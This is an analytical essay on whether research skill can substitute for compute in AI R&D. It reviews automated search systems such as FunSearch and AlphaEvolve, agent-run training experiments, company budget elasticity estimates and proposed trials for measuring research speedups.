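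In 2023, Chen and colleagues at Google published Lion, an optimizer found by a search over short programs that started from AdamW and then simplified by hand. Lion uses only the direction of each parameter's update, so it moves every parameter by the same amount, and it needs less memory than AdamW. Its developers reported up to a fivefold saving in compute on one image task. In later tests on language models, Kaddour and colleagues found that Lion's advantage vanished against a baseline with a properly decaying learning rate (*No Train No Gain*, 2023), and Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that Lion and Adam performed about equally well once both were tuned.

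Both searches could rewrite programs, which gave them much more freedom than choosing among a dozen operations. But they started from successful human designs.

### What this means for fixed compute

This history gives some support to the view that skill multiplies compute. The search compute used on the same image task fell by a factor of more than 30,000 in about 15 months, and faster chips accounted for only a small part of that. But the skill came mostly from people, who thought of searching for cells instead of whole networks, stopping weak runs and sharing weights. The programs' own choices added little.

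The factor of 30,000 is also measured against a very wasteful method. The advantage of ENAS or DARTS nearly disappears when the reference is a random pick from a well-designed space, which takes no search compute. Any compute multiplier depends on its reference. TasteVal's 2.3 is much smaller but more impressive, because its reference is the best attempt by human experts.

The results also partly support the view that compute is the bottleneck. The scores that took the least compute were often too inaccurate to guide a search, and accurate ones still required training. Running thousands of times as many trials also didn't bring proportionate progress, because the designs in each space were nearly equally good. However, more hardware wouldn't have fixed that. Further progress needed a better search space, which the programs couldn't create.

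### Agents that can change the search space

Language-model agents can edit any part of the training code, so they could in principle do the work that people did in NAS. But they may not use that freedom, and *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents that only adjust numerical settings would offer little beyond the older tuning tools.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared LLM agents with classical algorithms on tuning small language models, with equal budgets. When both had to choose from a fixed set of settings, the classical algorithms consistently won, largely because they were better at avoiding runs that crashed for lack of memory. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those two models are older than the ones that beat the human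 experts on TasteVal, so newer agents might do better. The best results came from a hybrid that used a language model for 30% of the trials and a classical optimizer for the rest.

There is also some evidence that language models can build good search spaces. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a model designed a starting network for each task and a space of variations around it, which a conventional search then explored. With the same published starting network, 160 trials in the model's space beat 500 trials in an existing human-designed space on two tasks. The full system, with the model's own starting network, did better still on all but one of the completed tasks. The first comparison is between two complete systems, so the space may not explain the whole improvement, but getting a better result from about a third of the trials would help a lab whose compute is fixed.

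*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit during a search. A statistical model chose settings within a space that a language model had defined. When progress stalled, the language model added or reshaped dimensions of the space, and results began to improve again. The same pattern appeared in three domains.

People still set the limits of such work. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent chose every hypothesis and code change, but people wrote the research brief, intervened at a few points and corrected some failures.

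*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim. Their system ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a low-compute alternative to the attention in ordinary Transformers, and found 105 designs that they describe as state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did, and both of those are human designs. That is a strong result for the finished network, but it doesn't measure how well the agent chose its experiments. A suitable measure, which Li and Talwalkar suggested in 2019, is how many times more compute random search would need to match a new method. Here that would mean making random changes to DeltaNet and counting how many experiments it took to find an equally good design.

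## Judgment and sampling volume in AI discovery systems

A language model can propose changes to a program that random edits would almost never produce. Discovery systems built on this idea still make hundreds to millions of attempts and keep the ones that score best. Their results help show when many attempts can make up for poor judgment about what to try.

### FunSearch and its millions of programs

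Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. A person supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions automatically, and a program skeleton with one function left to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favoring high scores and short code.
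2. A language model reads both versions, the worse one first, and writes a new one.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and discards it if it takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. If the new version works, it goes into the database with its score.

FunSearch divides its database of programs into separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

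FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values in each dimension, without any three points lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, a new record.

Only 4 of 140 runs found that cap set, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. At that rate, it would take about 103 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. An experiment on a related problem took about two million programs and would cost $800 to $1,400 to reproduce, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. If a cap set run cost the same, 103 runs would cost roughly $80,000 to $145,000.

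The researchers used the related problem, whose full solution has 3,003 elements, to test which parts of FunSearch mattered. The complete system found the full solution in two of five runs. Versions without the skeleton, the evolving database or the islands never found it. Five runs are too few to compare success rates, but each of these versions also found smaller solutions on average. No run with StarCoder, a weaker language model, found the full solution, though the results still led to a new record on the cap set problem.

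When random edits replaced the language model in FunSearch, the search stalled at least 240 elements short, even after more than 50 million programs, 25 times as many as FunSearch needed with the model. Sampling many programs worked only because the model's proposals were much better than random ones.

### AlphaEvolve and its thousands

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The system uses the same kind of loop but can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file. The prompt includes earlier programs, their scores and any background people provide. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, makes many of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer but better ones.

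FunSearch used millions of samples, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so each evaluation can use about 100 compute-hours. At that rate, two million evaluations would take 200 million compute-hours, while two thousand would take 200,000. AlphaEvolve also saves compute by giving each program a quick test first and running longer tests only on promising ones.

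AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and faster matrix code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The evaluator scored both without training runs. It tested the scheduling rule in a simulator and only timed the matrix code, because the edits couldn't change the code's results.

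Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did worse on two problems when they removed the database of earlier programs or the background in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, it also did worse when a single small model made all the proposals. The drop from millions of samples to thousands doesn't isolate the effect of better judgment, because the models, the prompts and the amount of editable code all changed together.

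The database lets the system build a solution in steps. Suppose a discovery needs three changes, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of proposing each one. Getting all three at once takes a million tries on average. If each change raises the score by itself, the system can find them one after another in about 300 tries. The matrix multiplication discovery took 15 successive changes. This advantage disappears if the changes help only in combination, because the system has no basis for keeping the first one.

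### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance therefore takes about 3 ÷ p attempts. The table applies this to evaluations that take 10 seconds on an ordinary processor and to ones that take 10 H100 hours at $2.50 an hour.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time at 10 seconds each | Cost at 10 H100 hours each |
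|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 hours | $750,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8.3 hours | $75,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes | $7,500 |

Raising an attempt's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 saves about three and a half days on one processor if each evaluation takes ten seconds, and more than $740,000 if each evaluation is a training run. A lab with a fixed budget of 30,000 H100 hours could make 3,000 of these training runs. It would have a 26% chance of success at the lower rate and be almost certain to succeed at the higher one.

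Better judgment may also require a more expensive model. Suppose a weak model costs 1 cent per proposal, and a model that is 100 times as likely to succeed costs $1 per proposal. Proposals then cost about $300 in total with either model, so the overall costs are similar if each evaluation takes ten seconds. If each evaluation is a training run, the totals are about $750,000 with the weak model and $7,800 with the stronger one.

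The formula overstates the benefit of volume in two ways. First, attempts by the same model are often similar. If the model has a 1 in 5,000 chance per attempt on half of all problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 1 in 10,000, but no number of attempts will solve more than half of the problems. Second, picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates how good it is, and the exaggeration grows with volume. The best of 300 useless changes will look like an improvement of about 2.9 standard deviations, and the best of 30,000 will look like one of about 4.1. A mathematical evaluator avoids this problem because it can check an answer exactly, but a training run gives only a noisy measurement.

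### ShinkaEvolve and simpler rivals

A discovery system must evaluate every program its model proposes, so a system that needs fewer samples also uses less compute for scoring. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's evaluation time rises in proportion to the number of model calls.

ShinkaEvolve, which Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI published in 2025, was designed to reduce that number. In one test, it had to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. After 150 rounds, at a cost of about $12, ShinkaEvolve slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result.

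Some of this efficiency may have come from human expertise. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that ShinkaEvolve's instructions included expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the center. All three of their runs with the hints reached the published result, compared with only one of three without them.

Gideoni and colleagues then compared more elaborate systems with two simple methods. Independent sampling runs the model on the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best answer. Conditioned sampling also gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the elaborate system under the same limit.

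| Type of problem | Limit | Elaborate system | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Hard optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The last row is closest to AI research because many of the attempts involve training a model. Independent sampling did worst there. This fits the idea that learning from earlier attempts matters more when a system can make only a few, but ten competitions are too small a sample to be sure.

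The choice of search space mattered more than the search method, as it had in neural architecture search. On one mathematical problem where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that result. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

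A more recent comparison, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), found that these simple methods did worse on the three domains it tested. But its own method, also simpler than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, was competitive with them. Both papers suggest that a discovery system can work without much of the usual machinery, but their results differ on whether plain repeated sampling is enough.

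Other results suggest that the choice of which programs to build on matters. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), performance collapsed when the model received random earlier programs instead of the best ones, even though it also received their scores. Conditioned sampling also picks earlier programs at random, yet it did well. One possible reason is that the models differed in strength. Gideoni and colleagues ran their simple methods on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the mathematical problems, while the *DeltaEvolve* test used the smaller GPT-5-mini and o3-mini. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used a 30-billion-parameter model and needed several evolutionary components to beat AlphaEvolve's results. A careful search procedure may therefore compensate for a weaker model and matter less as models improve, but none of these studies tested that directly.

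A search can also run out of good ideas. In one example from *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of AlphaEvolve-style search raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. Adding a step that researched new ideas, along with better debugging, brought clear improvements.

### When every trial is a training run

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies a simple search to model training. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes and checks the loss on held-out text. It keeps the change if the loss fell and undoes it otherwise.

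Karpathy let an agent work this way for about two days on a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 (3%) that helped. He reported that these changes also worked on a 24-layer model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Some of the 20 could still have been noise. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the agent kept every result that beat the previous best, chance alone would produce about six apparent improvements. But lucky scores on the small model wouldn't make the larger one train faster, so most of the 11% is probably real.

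Loops like this can also drift from the research question. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* observes that such systems tend to make small refinements to their metric instead of testing hypotheses. Its system, which studies robot navigation, records a prediction before each experiment and can't change it afterward. It also consults a stored record of the user's research taste. The system found a bottleneck that people had overlooked and disproved one of its own hypotheses. These findings are useful but don't measure how much compute the fixed predictions and the taste record saved.

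The AI company Prime Intellect tried much greater volume on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which contestants mainly change the optimizer to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement, using about $35,000 of compute at $2.50 per chip-hour.

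Later models got further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on this contest. Judging by its percentages, the starting point was about 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to about 2,600.

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Final best | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
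| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

In its first day, Opus 5 saved more than four times as many steps as GPT-5.5, which suggests that better judgment made a large difference. The comparison holds time fixed rather than experiment compute, so it doesn't give a compute multiplier. Returns also diminished quickly. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and only about 280 more over the next week. The contest uses a single model size, so the records don't show whether the agents' optimizers would help larger models.

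Agents clearly fit noise in another of Gideoni and colleagues' tests. Automated systems designed scaffolds for answering math contest questions, and each chose the one that scored highest on a small test set. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on a newer contest, compared with about 5% for a simple majority vote over several answers. Their scores also fell when the researchers repeated the original test. Retesting only the top fifth of candidates before choosing led to a better scaffold and used about half as much compute as testing every candidate more thoroughly.

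### Shallow and deep optimization

METR has examined what kind of ideas produced the progress in the main NanoGPT speedrun. According to the summary *evidence on ai r d progress from nanogpt*, contestants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The analysis sorts the contributions into four levels:

- **Shallow:** adjusting settings or upgrading a software library.
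- **Moderate:** adapting a method in a way that takes expertise.
- **Deep:** a new idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field.
- **Breakthrough:** a new research contribution that others adopt widely.

Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21, which leaves only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. So a system that tries many ordinary changes can make a lot of progress. That progress also frees compute for later experiments, since a training run in this contest once took 6 H100 hours and now takes about 0.2.

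So far, the agents' contributions to the main contest have been small. According to the history, they set four of the 77 records. The post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* gives two examples, which saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by using faster library calls and combining two operations on the chip. It puts Muon's gain at 21%, and matching that would take about 23 separate savings of 1%. The post also quotes Karpathy's own description of autoresearch's findings as "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

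Agents have had mixed results on a wider range of problems too. In Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues' *AIRS-Bench* (2026), agents beat the best published human result on 4 of 20 machine learning tasks and fell short on the other 16. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were much weaker than current ones, so that count is probably out of date.

A search that keeps only immediate improvements is poorly suited to ideas that need further changes before they work. For example, if a new optimizer needs a different learning rate, it may fail its first trial, and the search will then discard it.

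Someone also has to decide what to measure. People wrote the evaluators for FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and autoresearch. If an evaluator rewards the wrong thing, more attempts can't correct it. METR recently tested a related skill by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

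## What company records and controlled trials show

Companies regularly decide how much to spend on staff and how much on chips, a choice that tests of single researchers and agents leave out. How a company responds to cheaper chips should depend on how easily its researchers can make up for missing experiments. Company budgets are therefore indirect evidence on whether compute limits research.

### Estimating substitution from company budgets

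Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, from how the companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to wages. For example, σ is 2 if compute per employee quadruples when wages double relative to the price of compute.

Much of the data is approximate. Wages come from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include people who don't do research. Research compute is the roughest figure. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute from the models it released, then assumed research compute was always a third of that, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

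They fitted the CES formula twice, once with research compute as the input that researchers need and once with the number of frontier-scale experiments.

| Input combined with labor | Estimate of σ | Standard error, including data errors | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.66 | Substitutes |
| Frontier-scale experiments | −0.10 | 0.42 | Complements |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the second estimate is compatible with zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

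The same purchases can imply a σ above or below 1, depending on whether the research input is measured as compute or as frontier-scale experiments. As a simplified example, suppose that chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages while a company's staff grows tenfold and its research and training compute both grow 3,000-fold. Compute per employee has grown 300-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is about 2.5 (log 300 ÷ log 10). But a frontier-scale experiment now takes 3,000 times as much compute, which makes it 300 times as expensive relative to wages. The company runs as many of these experiments as before with ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen only tenfold after a 300-fold rise in price, and σ is about 0.4 (log 10 ÷ log 300).

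Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The adjustment reversed it, which counts against the first version. However, the second version relies heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. If research compute in the example had grown only 300-fold, the two estimates would be 1.5 and 0.8, much closer together. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but nobody has published figures that show whether the ratio changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

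Ho and Whitfill worked out the case between the two, where σ is 1. They put r, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort, at about 1, based on OpenAI's growth and estimates of software progress. If only labor can grow, r falls to about a third, because compute accounts for two thirds of the effort. Progress would then slow with each doubling, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

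These estimates treat all employees as equally productive, so they don't measure skill. The companies' budgets also can't show what a researcher far better than the best alive would be worth, because no company could hire one.

### The compute behind past innovations

Another approach is to estimate how much compute researchers used to develop ideas that turned out to matter. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations in pretraining (a language model's main training) used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he estimated the total computation used to develop it and the speed of the hardware used.

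Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Eight H100s provide about 70,000 H100 hours in a year, slightly less than the lowest estimate for the Moonlight run. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is good evidence that useful ideas don't always require large experiments, but a catalog of successes leaves out the compute spent on failures. If researchers tried ten ideas for each one that worked, each using the same amount of compute, the compute per success would be ten times what the catalog shows. Some ideas are also valuable only in large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, brought little benefit in 2019, when researchers mostly tested it on small models. According to Epoch AI, it became important as models grew.

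Barnett also found that, among innovations that took significant resources, the resources required doubled every year. With a fixed stock of chips, a lab could run half as many such projects each year as the year before, and an eighth as many after three years. But the figures measure what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Chips were becoming more plentiful throughout this period, so researchers had little reason to economize.

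### Companies with fewer chips

Chinese AI companies have had more reason to economize, because US export rules restrict their access to advanced chips. They also spend much less. In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly 20 to 60 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax or Z.ai. Such a ratio is not necessarily a compute multiplier, even when a smaller company releases a model nearly as good as the leader's.

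Part of the difference may be compute that DeepSeek hasn't disclosed. Its technical report on V3 gives about 2.8 million chip hours for training the model, but excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, its total would be four to eight times the reported figure.

Copying also saves compute without requiring better judgment. Suppose a leading company tests 50 methods and finds 5 that work. A follower that learns which 5 they were needs only a tenth of the experiments. Epoch AI found that several other companies followed within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, sometimes with several times less training compute. Just knowing that a method can work may help, because a company can then commit its resources to reproducing it. A follower can also benefit from compute that another company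 paid for through distillation, or training its model on a stronger model's answers.

Original work is better evidence of skill. For example, Moonlight's developers had to work out for themselves which settings to change when they adapted Muon to a much larger model. But we can't calculate a compute multiplier from their work, because nobody knows how far the same team would have got with OpenAI's chips or how OpenAI's researchers would have done with fewer chips.

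### What sped up Anthropic's research

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes the results. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

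The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute for them. Counting this growth lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

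labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this formula, extra compute accounts for half of a twofold speedup if R&D compute is about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been (2.2^0.45 ≈ 1.4, the square root of 2).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is weak evidence about a lab with fixed compute, because Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had more than quadrupled in a year.

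### What companies describe as scarce

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes shortages of both compute and human attention. It calls large-scale research progress "mostly a function of tools and resources," which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. It says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and that employees have far more ideas than the company can pursue. It also describes human code review as a new bottleneck and says people are better than AI at choosing problems and recognizing dead ends. It doesn't estimate how much faster research would go with more chips or more staff.

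Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared this proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and that of the newer Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. A model could save compute by catching some wrong turns, but if it made every decision, it would also replace some good choices with worse ones. Nobody ran the proposed steps to see how much compute they would have saved.

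OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If experiments were the only scarce input, the company would have little reason to give research compute to agents. But the share may have started very low. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would still leave most of the compute for other research.

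### A trial that measured human time

A randomized trial can separate the effect of a better AI model from differences between the people using it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold reduction in human time.

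The Fable 5 group could have made this saving with either more or less experiment compute than the Opus 4.6 group. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group tested 20 versions of the script in eight hours. The Fable 5 group would have used half the compute if it needed only 10 equally long tests to match the result, but twice as much if Fable 5 mainly wrote code faster and the group ran 40. The task also had a clear measure of success, so the result may not apply to open-ended research.

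But the finished script could save compute later. If it runs in half the time, a lab can do twice as many fine-tuning experiments on the same chips.

### Trials that would measure compute

Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing their progress. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Compute is less of a bottleneck if researchers lose little progress with much less of it, or if the algorithms usually still work at scale. Results would favor the skeptics if progress fell nearly in proportion to compute or the algorithms often failed in large runs. Few organizations have enough chips to run these tests at frontier scale.

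*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly varying both labor and compute, perhaps with AI agents as the labor. A less expensive option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The table shows the speed of progress predicted by the CES formula for three values of σ, with today's speed set to 1 and equal weights on labor and compute.

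| σ | A tenth of the compute | Twice the researchers | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.71 | 0.24 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

A survey about doubling the staff could reveal an extreme bottleneck, but managers can't realistically tell a speedup of 1.38 from one of 1.47. The predictions for the two higher values of σ differ much more when compute falls tenfold or labor grows a hundredfold. No company could hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but agents make the labor test possible.

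These trials would still not measure differences in skill. For that, a company would also have to vary who does the research. It could, for example, give a stronger and a weaker agent the same problems, with both ordinary and very small compute budgets. In the earlier example, with a skill of 2.3 and a σ of 0.71, the stronger agent progresses about 1.5 times as fast as the weaker one on an ordinary budget, whether skill multiplies compute or only labor. With a hundredth of the compute, it progresses 2.0 times as fast if skill multiplies compute, but 1.1 times as fast if skill multiplies only labor. METR's design could test this if it also randomly assigned chip budgets to participants.
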